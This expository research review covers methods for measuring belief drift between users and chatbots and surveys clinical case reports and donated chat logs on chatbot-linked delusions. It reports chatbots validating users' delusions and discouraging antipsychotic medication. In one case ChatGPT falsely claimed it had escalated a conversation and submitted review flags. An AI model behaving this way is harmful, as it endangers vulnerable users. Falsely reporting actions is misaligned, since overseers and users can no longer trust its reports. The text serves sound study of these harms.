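The fraction is 8/10, or 0.8, for Ben and 0 for Ana. It means little when a session hardly changed the person's rating, and a conversation with a neighbour during the week can raise or lower it. It is also sensitive to errors in the starting rating, which appears in both the numerator and the denominator. If Ana gave 45 by mistake before one session, her carry-over would be 5/15, or a third, when nothing had carried over. Adding up the changes over many sessions before dividing reduces the problem.

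Time to a threshold is the number of the first session in which a rating reaches a chosen level. Ben's confidence first reaches 80 after session 6, and Ana's never does. The model of Chandra and colleagues sets a threshold of 99% for a catastrophic spiral. The measure is useful for finding people who might act on a belief, but it is poor at showing drift, because someone who starts at 75 can reach 80 sooner than Ben without changing faster.

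Noise also produces false crossings, and more of them the longer the study runs. If the threshold is two standard deviations of rating error above a person's true, constant level, the chance of at least one false crossing is 13% over six ratings and 50% over thirty. Requiring two crossings in a row reduces the number of false crossings.

Cross-influence is the effect of one party's past on the other party, after controlling for the second party's own past, as in the test for temporal dependence. In the two-equation loop, c is the chatbot's effect on the user and e is the user's effect on the chatbot.

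Ben's data are useless for this test because his chatbot's endorsement always equals 1.5 times his starting confidence minus 25. The two series therefore contain the same information, and no statistical method can determine which of them predicts his next rating. Researchers need data from weeks in which endorsement rose or fell for reasons unrelated to Ben. The surest way to get them is to vary the chatbot's behavior at random.

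The half-life of an influence is the time it takes to lose half its strength:

half-life = ln 2 / λ

Here λ is the rate of fading, so a fraction e^(−λ) remains after each step. An influence that loses 20% per session has a half-life of 3.1 sessions. Carry-over covers a single gap between sessions, and half-life describes what happens afterwards. If each of Ben's gains had kept losing 20% per session, his starting ratings would have been 30, 38, 44, 50, 54 and 57, and would eventually have levelled off at 70. His actual ratings rose in a straight line, so 8 of every 10 points stayed.

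A reported half-life should state its unit. Mehta and colleagues count in turns and reset all influence to zero when a new conversation begins, so their half-lives can't show carry-over between conversations. The formula also holds only if influence keeps fading at a constant rate. If a belief rises by 20 points, loses 10 overnight and keeps the other 10 for good, a half-life of one day would wrongly imply that almost none of the rise remains after a week.

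The last measure is recovery after a correction:

recovery = (peak − later level) / (peak − original level)

Suppose Ben is at 80 after his sixth session and drops to 50 after reading an independent audit that found no rounding. He has lost 30 of the 50 points he had gained, so his recovery is 0.6. If he is at 65 a week later, his recovery has shrunk to 0.3. He may have forgotten the audit, or the chatbot may have persuaded him to discount it, so the researcher needs to know whether he used the chatbot that week. Mehta and colleagues also want evaluations to test whether a chatbot can recover after producing a harmful message.

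Ben's fall after the audit is a reasonable revision, and a study should be able to tell such revisions from drift. *BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) attempts this with 2,400 constructed user histories of 10 to 50 sessions each. Annotators recorded the user's belief after every session and logged any new evidence, and the tested models had to estimate that belief. The Evidence Sensitivity Index is the share of sessions with new evidence in which the model's estimate moves noticeably, minus the same share in sessions designed to make the estimate drift without new evidence. None of this measures a chatbot's influence on a user, but the same subtraction would work well on ratings from real people.

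Their Drift Coherence Score is less useful. In sessions without evidence, it compares the direction of the model's estimated change with the direction of the true change and subtracts their similarity from 1. A high score is meant to indicate resistance to drift. But if the user's belief doesn't change, every model scores 1 regardless of its estimate, and if the belief does change, a model that tracks it perfectly scores about 0.

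### The martingale test

Suppose Ben is at 60 and can foresee that next week he will, on average, be at 65. Then he already has reason to be at 65 today. A well-calibrated person may expect to change their mind but can't predict in which direction. Mathematicians call a process with this property a martingale. The test looks for violations by fitting a line:

next change = β₀ + β₁ × present belief + error

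For a well-calibrated person, both β₀ and β₁ are zero. A positive β₁ means high beliefs tend to rise further and low ones to fall further, a sign of entrenchment. A negative β₁ means beliefs tend to swing back, as they do when people overreact to the latest evidence.

*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) applied the test to language models reasoning on their own. Six models forecast events, considered opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView and judged conference papers, while a separate model rated the belief expressed at each step of reasoning from 0 to 1. The paper calls β₁ the Martingale Score. It was positive in 51 of 54 set-ups that used step-by-step reasoning, averaging 0.037 for forecasts and 0.103 for the Reddit opinions. At 0.103, the gap between two beliefs that start 0.10 apart widens by about 0.01 per step. In forecasting, where the answers later became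 known, scores further from zero were associated with less accurate predictions.

Results from other tests are more mixed. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) found that the answers of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, drifted at the start of a generated sequence and then mostly settled. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, had five newer models choose laboratory experiments in batches. The models overreacted to incoming results but showed no entrenchment. The difference from *Martingale Score* may come from the tasks, since the models in that paper mostly reasoned without new data. These studies all measure a model's own expressed beliefs. The same regression would work on a user's ratings, but there are several ways to misread it.

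One mistake is to look only at β₁, as a study would if it reported only the Martingale Score. Ben's confidence rises by 8 points whether he starts at 30 or at 62, so his β₁ is zero and the study would miss his drift, which is all in β₀.

A user can also get a positive score without reasoning badly. The naive user in Chandra and colleagues' model calculates every update correctly, yet a fully sycophantic chatbot moves her on average from 60% to 61.5%, or from 40% to 38.5%, a score of about 0.15.

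Noise does the most damage. If someone's rating happens to be too high today, the next one will probably be lower, and the regression counts this as a swing back. Akke and colleagues show that a perfectly calibrated person would appear to have a score of

−σ² / (V + σ²)

where V is the variance of true beliefs and σ² the variance of the rating error. If true beliefs have a standard deviation of 20 points and ratings an error of 10, the result is −0.2. Real entrenchment of 0.1 would then show up as −0.12, and the researcher would report overreaction. This kind of noise can't explain the positive scores that He and colleagues found, because it pushes scores down.

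The remedy is to bring in the previous rating, whose error is unrelated to the errors in the present and next ones:

corrected score = Cov(next change, previous belief) / Cov(present belief, previous belief)

In a simulation with a perfectly rational agent, the uncorrected score was −0.035 and the corrected score was 0.002. The correction needs at least three ratings per person, and it fails if people remember last week's rating and repeat it.

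Akke and colleagues also use a test by Augenblick and Rabin that compares how much a belief moves with how much more certain the person becomes. For a probability p, the sum of squared changes should on average equal the fall in p(1 − p). If someone goes from 0.50 to 0.90 in five equal steps, the squared changes total 0.032, while p(1 − p) falls by 0.16. This can happen to one person by luck, but if it happens to many, they are becoming certain too smoothly, which is another sign of entrenchment. Ben's climb from 30 to 70 gives the opposite result, more movement than gain in certainty, because he ends exactly as uncertain as he began. The test therefore can't replace looking at the slope.

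### What distorts the numbers

Noisy labels usually make drift look smaller than it is. Mehta and colleagues label chatbot messages with a model that finds 82% of the messages human raters consider endorsements of a delusion, and 75% of its flags are correct. If its error rates were the same throughout their logs, a real rise of 12 percentage points would appear as about 9. Labels can also create false drift if their errors change over time, for instance if a labelling model flags more messages as the vocabulary gets stranger. Having human raters label a sample from every session, in shuffled order, would expose this.

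Conversations also vary between runs with identical settings. When Nogueira and colleagues ran 148 conversations twice, the verdict was the same in 79.1% of pairs, so one conversation per condition is too few.

Regression to the mean affects any study that recruits people because they scored high. With the spread and error used above and an average of 50, people who rate their belief at 80 will average about 74 the next time, even if nobody's belief has changed. This drop would make a treatment seem to work and might make a harmful chatbot seem harmless. A comparison group recruited the same way would show the same 6-point drop.

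Drift looks smaller near the top of the scale because the scale stops at 100%. Ben's chatbot can't keep adding 12 points, because it would pass 100% in session 8. Converting percentages to log-odds spreads out the top of the scale, so that going from 90% to 99% is about as large a step as going from 50% to 92%. The conversion suits a model's probabilities better than people's ratings, since many people say 100 when they only mean "very sure".

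Dropout can raise the average even when no one changes. Suppose five users stay at 30 and five stay at 70. If the five sceptics at 30 lose interest and leave, the average rises from 50 to 70. Calculating a slope for each person avoids this error, but it can't show what happened to the people who left.

The chatbot may also change without notice. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) put the same questions to five chatbot configurations twice a day for 30 days, always in fresh temporary chats, and found three unannounced shifts. When Mistral moved the account to a new interface, the chatbot's average confidence in its judgments of presidential actions fell from 4.05 to 2.92 out of 5, and the main visible sign was a renamed option. Claude Opus 5 became markedly more neutral on five days in the week before its successor came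 out, then returned to normal. A user whose sessions straddled one of these shifts would have seen a change in stance that the conversation did not cause.

Vasilyev's design also separates noise from drift by comparing answers from different days with two answers from the same day. On a scale from −5 to +5, same-day answers from the Claude and Gemini configurations differed by 0.27 to 0.39 points on average. Across all five configurations, a one-day gap added 0.08 to 0.20 points to the difference, most likely because the order of the questions changed daily. In every configuration except Mistral's, another 24 days added 0.06 to 0.14. Reordering the questions therefore probably mattered about as much as waiting nearly a month, which is a good reason to keep probes identical.

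Asking people about a belief repeatedly can draw their attention to it and can also keep their answers from changing, since someone who said 60 last week may say 60 again to be consistent. Researchers can estimate the overall effect of repeated asking by questioning a random subset only at the beginning and the end.

Stable differences between people can be mistaken for chatbot influence. Suppose half of the users believe the theory at a constant level of 30 and their chatbots always endorse it in 20% of replies, while the other half believe it at a constant 70 and their chatbots always endorse it in 80%. No one's belief changes, but a regression that pools everyone would estimate that the chatbot raises belief by 0.67 points per percentage point of endorsement. This happens because ratings are noisy, so endorsement predicts a person's true belief better than their last rating does. Giving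 each person their own baseline, as Mehta and colleagues do, corrects for this. It works poorly with only six sessions, because the baseline then rests on the same few ratings whose changes it should help to explain, which makes beliefs seem to fade faster than they do.

The table compares the measures against the five requirements for demonstrating a loop over weeks. None of the measures can establish the fourth requirement without a comparison group.

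| Measure | User's belief rises | Chatbot's endorsement rises | Each depends on the other | Rise exceeds that without the chatbot | Part of the rise lasts to the next session |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope of 0–100 ratings | Yes | No | No | With a comparison group | Yes, if taken before sessions |
| Peters Delusion Inventory | Weakly | No | No | With a comparison group | Weakly |
| Behaviour outside the chat | Indirectly | No | No | With a comparison group | Indirectly |
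| Labels on user's messages | Weakly | No | No | With a comparison group | Weakly |
| Slope of endorsement rate | No | Yes | No | No | Chatbot only |
| Escalation beyond the user | No | Partly | No | No | No |
| Fixed probe, with and without history | No | Yes | User to chatbot only | No | Chatbot only |
| Carry-over | No | No | No | With a comparison group | Yes |
| Time to a threshold | Partly | Partly | No | With a comparison group | No |
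| Cross-influence | No | No | Yes, as prediction | No | Only if measured between sessions |
| Half-life | No | No | No | No | Only if measured in sessions or days |
| Recovery after a correction | No | No | No | With a comparison group | Partly |
| Martingale test | Partly | No | No | No | No |

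## Case reports and clinical records

Much of the clinical evidence on chatbots and delusions comes from case reports, in which a clinician describes one patient after the episode. None of these patients rated their beliefs from 0 to 100 before falling ill, so the reports can't be used to calculate slopes or carry-over fractions. Several clinicians read the chat log, though, and could compare what the chatbot wrote with what the patient and family remembered.

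### Episodes that took hours or days

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes Ms. A, a 26-year-old medical professional with depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, who took an antidepressant and a daily stimulant. She had never been psychotic or manic. She first used OpenAI's GPT-4o after a 36-hour sleep deficit while on call. Along with routine questions, she asked about her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, and whether he had left an AI version of himself for her to find.

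She spent another sleepless night pressing the chatbot to "unlock" information about her brother. It warned her that it could never replace him and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. But it also listed traces of him online and wrote that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging. As she grew more convinced, it told her that she wasn't crazy and was "at the edge of something". Several hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and sure that she could communicate with him.

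Her delusions cleared on antipsychotic medication, and she went home after a week. Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant, and she went back to long conversations with ChatGPT. By then it ran on GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate". Three months later, after losing sleep on a trip, she again believed she was in touch with her brother, and she also believed ChatGPT was taking over her phone.

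The first episode looks like a belief loop. Live Science describes the chatbot's replies as increasingly affirming over the night, while her conviction rose. But the decisive exchanges took place in one night, so they can't show reinforcement over weeks. The second episode weakens the case for blaming the chatbot, because Pierre and colleagues acknowledge that those delusions arose largely without ChatGPT's encouragement. Both episodes involved lost sleep and the stimulant.

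*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties with no psychiatric history. At a recreational event he took about 10 grams of dried psilocybin mushrooms and some liquid psilocybin, along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. Over the next six nights he slept about five hours in total. He also had long, emotional conversations with GPT-4o about what he took to be a spiritual awakening.

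His log begins after the drugs and ends in the emergency department. ChatGPT gave some sensible advice, telling him to sleep and not to leave his job without a plan, but most of its replies encouraged him. When he asked whether he had "completed life", it told him he had completed "Level 1 of Enlightenment". When he asked what mania was, it replied that mania usually involves a loss of insight, whereas he was checking in and wanting care. It also discouraged him from taking olanzapine, the antipsychotic the hospital had prescribed, and he refused the drug, citing a chatbot's advice.

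The hospital detained him. He then accepted olanzapine, staff wrote "no ChatGPT" into his care plan, and he improved over two weeks. During a later six-week voluntary stay, he again refused olanzapine and still recovered.

Shah and Morrin consider the drugs the more likely cause and call any contribution from the chatbot speculative. They group the chatbot's replies by theme rather than date, so their excerpts don't show whether its endorsement grew over time. They found no request for a supportive tone in this log, though the user could have made one in another chat.

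### Episodes that followed months of use

*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents confiscated her phone and found thousands of messages with a chatbot. The messages began three months before her parents took her to hospital. She was lonely, had been bullied by other children, and had a history of anxiety, depressive symptoms and suicidal thoughts. Mood disorders ran in her family. The chatbot told her, falsely, that someone she liked returned her feelings. When she asked about past lives and ancestral practices, its replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. She later said she would stay up for five hours at night talking to it.

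In the week before admission she had a cold, did not sleep and was sometimes confused. She had also been drinking highly caffeinated energy drinks. She arrived with delusions of grandeur and hallucinations of ancestors and politicians. Her manic symptoms resolved over three weeks of treatment that included olanzapine, but about two months after admission she became depressed, and doctors diagnosed bipolar disorder.

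The ancestors appear in both the chats and the hallucinations, and three months is long enough for reinforcement to accumulate. But Aquilina gives no dates for the replies about supernatural powers, so they could have come at any point in that period. Given her family history, the patient might have had a manic episode without the chatbot. The chatbot could also have contributed without strengthening any belief, since five hours of chatting at night reduces sleep whatever the subject, and sleep loss is a risk factor for mania.

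In August 2026, Danish psychiatrists reported a case with fewer competing explanations. The patient, a man in his twenties, had no drug use and no personal or family history of mental illness, though he was under strain from his master's thesis and serious illness among his relatives. Three months before his admission, he uploaded about 200 pages of his diary to ChatGPT and asked for a psychological assessment. Over roughly the next four weeks, he came to believe that he belonged to a secret resistance movement that could protect Europe from American tariffs by predicting the stock market. ChatGPT validated these ideas, linked them to world events and urged him to keep them from people who did not understand him.

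His family first noticed a change eight weeks before the admission, when he was elated on a trip and slept less than usual. That was about a month after the diary upload, which is consistent with the chatbot contributing, although relatives can miss the start of a manic episode. Sleep loss is a weaker explanation here than in the other cases, because his smartwatch showed about eight hours of sleep on most nights. He is certain that he would not have fallen ill without ChatGPT, and his psychiatrists agree. They examined its role only months later, after he read a newspaper article about similar cases and contacted the journalist.

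### A delusion that came before heavy chatbot use

*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man with social anxiety who believed that online media were sending him coded messages about a mission. He had barely improved after six weeks on the antipsychotic paliperidone, and by then he was spending several hours a day with a chatbot he called Noah. When he raised concerns about his medicine, the chatbot validated his belief that "all chemicals are poisons" and encouraged him to skip doses.

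The chatbot could therefore have kept his delusion going without endorsing it, by endorsing a belief about medicine instead. A study that tracked only messages about the mission would have missed the harm.

His clinicians switched him to long-acting injections. He also agreed to delete his chat history, turn off the chatbot's memory, use it only briefly and under supervision, and get his main support from an in-person group. His conviction weakened over about three months. The injections alone might explain this, since his stability closely followed how reliably he accepted them.

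### The Brooks transcript

Allan Brooks, who was not a patient in a case report, talked with ChatGPT for nearly a month in May 2025 and later shared the transcript of more than a million words. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, analysed it in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025). ChatGPT told Brooks that the world's fate was in his hands and that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet. It urged him to report them to the National Security Agency, and it treated signals from his future self as evidence that he could not die. According to Fortune (2025), the experience left Brooks worried that he had an undiagnosed mental disorder.

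Adler also labeled messages in parts of the transcript using automated classifiers that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had built and released that March. *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals* reports that in a sample of 200 messages, more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering agreement". Futurism reports that more than 90% affirmed that Brooks was unique.

These figures measure how often ChatGPT agreed, but not whether it agreed more over time. Two hundred messages spread evenly over four weeks would give 50 a week. That is enough to reliably detect a rise of about 25 percentage points between the first week and the last, but it could easily miss a rise of 15 points. The transcript is long enough for a far larger sample.

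Near the end, the chatbot does follow Brooks in the opposite direction. When he realised what had happened and wrote that OpenAI needed to know, ChatGPT answered that it was escalating the conversation for review, and later that it had submitted several critical flags. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT could do neither.

### Whether the chatbot causes the delusion or supplies its content

Tong, Gong and Yao (2026) point out in *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* that people with psychosis have worked current technology into their delusions for over a century. A man who thinks the radio is sending him messages would probably still be ill without a radio, and would have delusions about something else. On this view, chatbots appear in delusions because they are widely used. Pierre and colleagues take this possibility seriously, and add that some media coverage could reflect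 a moral panic.

Heavy use can also be a symptom of mania, which makes people talkative and sleepless, and a chatbot is available at any hour. Shah and Morrin's patient was also approaching strangers that week, so his long chats may have been another symptom of an episode that the drugs had started. In that case, use and grandiosity would rise together in a chat log because the illness was driving both.

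A common argument for distinguishing chatbots from radio is that chatbots answer. Pierre and colleagues conclude from Ms. A's logs that the chatbot played "a facilitating or mediating role" in forming her delusions, which television and radio often do not. Tom Pollak, a neuropsychiatrist quoted by the Pulitzer Center, says that people have long had delusions about machines but are probably now having them with machines for the first time. The man who asked ChatGPT what mania was did so when a good answer could have helped him, but the reply gave him a reason to think that he didn't have it. He later gave the same prompt to a different language model, which suggested that he see a doctor or other health professional. Though informal, this test suggests that the harmful reply wasn't inevitable.

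The reply shows that a chatbot can take part in a delusion in a way that a radio can't, but not that the person would have stayed well without the chatbot. An illness can begin for other reasons, and a chatbot can still affect how firmly the person holds the delusion, how long it lasts and whether they take their medicine. Jutla, a neuropsychiatrist who was not involved in Ms. A's care, told Live Science that the chatbot was unlikely to be the sole cause, which leaves open the possibility that it was a partial cause.

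Chat logs could help settle part of the dispute, because a researcher can check whether the user or the chatbot first wrote each element of a delusion. If the chatbot introduced the central ideas and the user then adopted them, the comparison with radio doesn't explain the content of that user's delusion. This would not establish what caused the illness.

### How to make a case more informative

*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* argues that the risk rarely appears at a single tipping point and that clinicians should follow how it develops over days or weeks. For a case report, that means a dated timeline with messages in one column and symptoms in another. The symptom column should supplement the patient's memory with other evidence, such as texts to relatives, missed shifts, prescriptions and sleep-tracker data. In the 13-year-old's case, dates would show whether the replies about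 supernatural powers came before her sleepless week or during it.

Evidence of the belief before the first chat is harder to find, because people seldom write down a suspicion they barely hold. The Danish patient is an exception, since comparing his 200 pages of diary with the later conversations could show which of his ideas about the resistance movement predated them. Ms. A's account of a longstanding tendency to "magical thinking" is less useful, because she gave it afterwards and it doesn't show what she already believed about her brother.

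Recovery after a person stops using the chatbot would be good evidence of the chatbot's influence if nothing else changed at the same time, but other things usually change too. Shah and Morrin's patient lost access to ChatGPT just as he was starting olanzapine and catching up on sleep, and after he had stopped taking the drugs. The Danish patient kept using ChatGPT on the ward, and it kept confirming his ideas while staff saw his delusions weaken. He later admitted that he was still psychotic when he left and had known what to say to get out, so the apparent improvement is weak evidence that his delusions didn't depend on ChatGPT's endorsement.

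A cleaner test would change only the person's chatbot use and measure conviction with the same question every day before and after the change. The result would still be weak evidence in mania or drug-induced psychosis, because those episodes often end within weeks. A relapse each time the person went back to the chatbot would be more convincing, but no doctor could ethically arrange one.

### Counts from health records and a support group

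Olsen and colleagues searched the notes of 53,974 psychiatric patients in one Danish region, from September 2022 to June 2025, for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 variant spellings. They found 181 notes on 126 patients. Two assessors judged the notes on 38 of these patients compatible with harm from chatbot use. Delusions were the main problem in 11 of the 38, and problems among the others included self-harm and eating disorders. The notes also described 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, for instance to understand their symptoms.

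The 38 may include patients whose illness a chatbot did not worsen, because the criteria for harm included a delusion about a chatbot. But the search may also have missed cases, because it could find only what staff had written down, and nobody was systematically asking patients about chatbots. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who leads the group, calls the cases "the tip of the iceberg" in Aarhus University's *New research*. Østergaard also attributes part of the rise over time to greater awareness among staff.

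A newer study distinguishes chatbot use from delusions that merely mention AI. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched records at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee from December 2022 to April 2026. Among 215,712 patients, they found 73 who had both a psychotic disorder and a relevant mention of AI. Chatbot use had worsened psychosis in 28 of them, or 0.013% of all patients. Another 28 had delusions involving AI but no documented chatbot use, much as earlier patients had delusions involving radio. The remaining 17 had used chatbots for neutral purposes such as finding recipes.

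Bergson and colleagues judged that a chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 of the 28 harmful cases and had brought on symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three. Seventeen of the 28 patients were in a first psychotic episode, a larger share than in either comparison group. They may not have been well beforehand, since 24 of the 28 had a history of outpatient treatment. Clinicians may also ask more about recent habits when a psychosis is new and unexplained, which could inflate the share of first episodes.

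Of the four categories, the closest to a belief loop is harmful narratives that develop through back-and-forth dialogue, and no patient fell into it. This is poor evidence that loops are rare, because clinical notes seldom record dialogue. Clinicians documented 24 of the 28 cases after GPT-4o came out in May 2024, but this timing is also hard to interpret, because that period makes up more than half of the study and chatbot use was growing throughout.

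Such counts also depend on which clinicians are looking for cases. *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* (Becker's Behavioral Health) mentions a Vanderbilt psychologist who saw seven patients in one year whose delusions escalated after long conversations with AI. If all seven are among the 28, one clinician supplied a quarter of the total. Pierre has seen "a handful", according to UCSF (2026).

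Staff and volunteers at the Human Line Project, a support group founded in March 2025, search Reddit and other forums for stories of harm and send questionnaires to users or to worried friends and relatives. The Logic, a Canadian news site, reported more than 240 documented cases and later reported that the group had helped 357 people. Michigan Public (2026) reported around 200 members in January, and The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain* gives about 400, but members include friends and family. Because these figures variously count cases, people helped and members, they don't form a trend.

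The group also referred 12 of the 19 people whose logs Stanford researchers analysed, and it now employs Brooks. The press stories, the tally and the donated logs therefore overlap, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

Case reports can establish that something happens. A few well-documented logs are enough to show that ChatGPT endorsed the delusions of acutely ill people and discouraged one of them from taking an antipsychotic. Researchers can also use cases to decide what to measure, including lost sleep and missed medication. But cases can't show that chatbots cause psychosis, and *The Parallel Consultation*, a 2026 review, states that the same limit applies to this whole body of evidence.

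Case reports can't be used to calculate a rate of harm because nobody knows how many cases went unnoticed, how many people used chatbots in a similar way without harm, or how many of those who fell ill would have done so anyway. Suppose 300 people in a city have a first psychotic episode each year, and half of the city's adults use chatbots. Even if chatbots were harmless, about 150 of those people would be users, and some of their logs would contain endorsements of their delusions. If chatbots caused ten more episodes, researchers searching for cases would find up to about 160 users with psychosis but couldn't tell which ten the chatbots had caused.

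## Chat logs donated by users who reported harm

People who describe an episode afterwards often leave out the chatbot's part in it. Of the 185 reports in *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use*, 102 clearly described delusions, but only 50 of those mentioned a chatbot validating the person's beliefs, though the form for relatives and friends didn't ask about validation. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 users. They labelled at least five chatbot messages in every user's log as endorsing a delusion.

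### The 19 logs

From September 2025 to January 2026, Moore and colleagues ran a survey for people who felt that a chatbot had harmed them, and invited them to upload their logs. They advertised it on a private social media site, in public announcements and by word of mouth. The Human Line Project passed on other logs with the donors' consent and identifiers removed, and journalists referred some people they had written about. The researchers left out logs that weren't in English, that software couldn't easily read, or that showed no sign of delusions. Every log in the study shows signs of delusions because the researchers selected for them.

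The logs vary widely in size. The largest has 121,415 messages, 31% of the total, and the three largest together have 57%. Five donors gave a single conversation each. The logs contain 4,761 conversations, with a median length of 14 messages and a maximum of 5,067. Where the model is known, it was OpenAI's GPT-4o in 81% of cases and GPT-5 in 12%. Both models are now old.

Eleven of the logs are dated. Each spans 346 to 1,006 days, and together they contain 94% of all the messages, so they could be used to study changes over weeks and months. The published analyses have so far looked at what happens within conversations.

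### How a language model labelled the messages

Moore and colleagues developed their codes by reading the logs. A code is a yes-or-no question about one message, such as whether the chatbot claims to have feelings. They started with 53 and ended with 28, which cover sycophancy, romantic and platonic attachment, delusional content, mental health, and harm to oneself or others. Many of the codes also fit harmless conversations, and the researchers advise against using them to sort delusional logs from ordinary ones.

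Google's Gemini 3 Flash then served as an LLM judge, a language model that labels messages against a written rubric. It scored how well each code fit a message from 0 to 10, using the three previous messages as context. Most codes counted as present at a score of 7 or more, but codes about harm and a few others required at least 9.

The researchers checked the judge against their own labels for 560 messages, 20 for each code, with three people rating every message. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the people scored 0.613 with each other, and the judge scored 0.566 with their majority. The judge therefore did nearly as well as a person, but on a task where people often disagree. The table shows how often some of the main codes occurred and how many of the judge's positive labels the human majority confirmed. Each share is averaged over the 19 participants,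 so the largest logs don't dominate.

| Code | Share of that party's messages | Positive labels confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot praises or encourages the user | 65.0% | 15 of 18 |
| Chatbot ascribes grand significance to the user or the ideas | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Chatbot endorses a delusion | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
| Chatbot implies that it is sentient | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |
| Chatbot expresses romantic interest | 9.1% | 11 of 12 |
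| User implies that the chatbot is sentient | 20.6% | 7 of 12 |
| User endorses a delusion | 15.5% | 8 of 12 |
| User expresses romantic interest | 5.8% | 9 of 12 |

The 37.5% figure for grand significance is the least reliable of these. If only 4 in 13 positive labels are correct, the true share is closer to 12%. The figure for sentience claims is much more reliable.

The two codes for endorsing a delusion matter most here because the later modelling depends on them. Their precision (the share of positive labels that are correct) is 75% for the chatbot, with a 95% range of about 47% to 91%, and 67% for the user, with a range of about 39% to 86%. Each estimate is based on 12 positive labels.

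The judge may also find less than the reported 82% of the chatbot's endorsements and 80% of the user's. Half of the checked messages came from those the judge had already labelled positive, which makes misses look rare. For each of these codes, the judge left eight of the 20 messages unlabelled, and people labelled two of those eight as endorsements. If a quarter of all unlabelled messages were endorsements, the judge would be finding a little over half of the chatbot's endorsements and about a third of the user's. Eight messages per code are far too few to establish this, but there is no other evidence on the point.

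Moore and colleagues manually checked every message the judge had labelled as expressing suicidal or violent thoughts, and confirmed 69 of 81 for suicide and 82 of 133 for violence. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help after 56.4% of the suicidal messages. The researchers also report that it encouraged or facilitated self-harm after 9.9%, but people had confirmed only 3 of 10 positive labels for that behaviour.

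These frequencies are all averages over a whole log, so they can't show drift. They also don't show whether the user or the chatbot led. The judge found 59,822 chatbot endorsements and 27,677 user endorsements, but chatbots tend to write longer messages, which have more room for endorsements.

Interviews offer a partial check on whether the donors meant what they typed. Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, interviewed nine people who had been through such episodes. Moore and colleagues say that many of their donors gave interviews and that the accounts match the logs. The match makes it less likely that the donors were joking or writing fiction. But the interviews rely on memory, so they can't date a change in conviction to a particular week.

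### Romantic messages and long conversations

Messages about love or sentience are associated with longer conversations. For each message label, Moore and colleagues predicted how many messages remained in a conversation from whether the current message had that label and how far into the conversation it appeared. Compared with messages at the same point without the label, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long after either party expressed romantic interest, and more than 50% longer after a chatbot message implied sentience.

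Romantic talk may keep people in a conversation, people in long conversations may be more likely to turn romantic, and some people may be prone to both. The paper's abstract is consistent with either causal direction, but its conclusion states that relational themes "promoted" very long conversations.

The analysis can't support the stronger wording because it measures a message's position as a fraction of the conversation. At any given fraction, the number of messages remaining is proportional to the total. For example, halfway through, a 40-message conversation has 20 messages left and a 400-message conversation has 200. The regression therefore in effect compares the lengths of whole conversations, and even a romantic message close to the end of a long one counts as evidence for the link. A more informative analysis would take conversations that have all reached message 50 and test whether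 a romantic message at that point predicts how many more follow, comparing each person only with themselves.

A similar problem affects the finding that the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely than usual to express romantic interest within three messages of the user doing so. The baseline is the average over all the logs, including those of the four users, out of 19, who wrote fewer than five romantic messages. Part of the ratio therefore reflects differences between users rather than the chatbot's response to a romantic message.

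### A model in which influence builds up and fades

Mehta and colleagues tried to separate the user's influence from the chatbot's, using nearly all of the same messages (390,447). For each message, they kept only the label for whether it endorses a delusion. In their model, each endorsement adds to a running total of influence, which shrinks by a fixed proportion at every turn. Each of the four pathways has its own total: reinforcement (chatbot to user), mirroring (user to chatbot), entrenchment (user to self) and self-consistency (chatbot to itself).

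log-odds that the user endorses = α_H + β_CH z_CH + β_HH z_HH

log-odds that the chatbot endorses = α_C + β_HC z_HC + β_CC z_CC

The subscripts H and C stand for human and chatbot, and in each pair the source of the influence comes first, so CH is the chatbot's influence on the user. Each α is a baseline, each β is the strength of a pathway, and each z is a running total. The baselines and strengths differ from person to person. Before every message by the speaker whose behaviour the equation predicts, the total becomes

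new z = e^(−λ) × (old z + u)

Here λ is the rate at which the pathway's influence fades, and u counts new endorsements. For influence from the other party, u is the number of endorsing messages that party has sent since the speaker last wrote. For self-influence, u is 1 if the speaker's previous message was an endorsement and 0 otherwise.

The man with the water bill can serve as an example. Count a message as an endorsement if it treats the rounding as fact, and suppose, using invented values, that his baseline is −2, both pathways leading to him have a strength of 1, and both totals halve at each of his turns. He asks whether the company rounds up, and the chatbot endorses the idea. He then endorses it, and so does the chatbot. Next he asks how to read his meter, and the chatbot only explains how. Then he writes a fourth message.

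| His message | New chatbot endorsements | z from chatbot | z from himself | Log-odds | Chance that he endorses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2.00 | 12% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | −1.50 | 18% |
| 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 | −0.75 | 32% |
| 4 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.25 | −1.38 | 20% |

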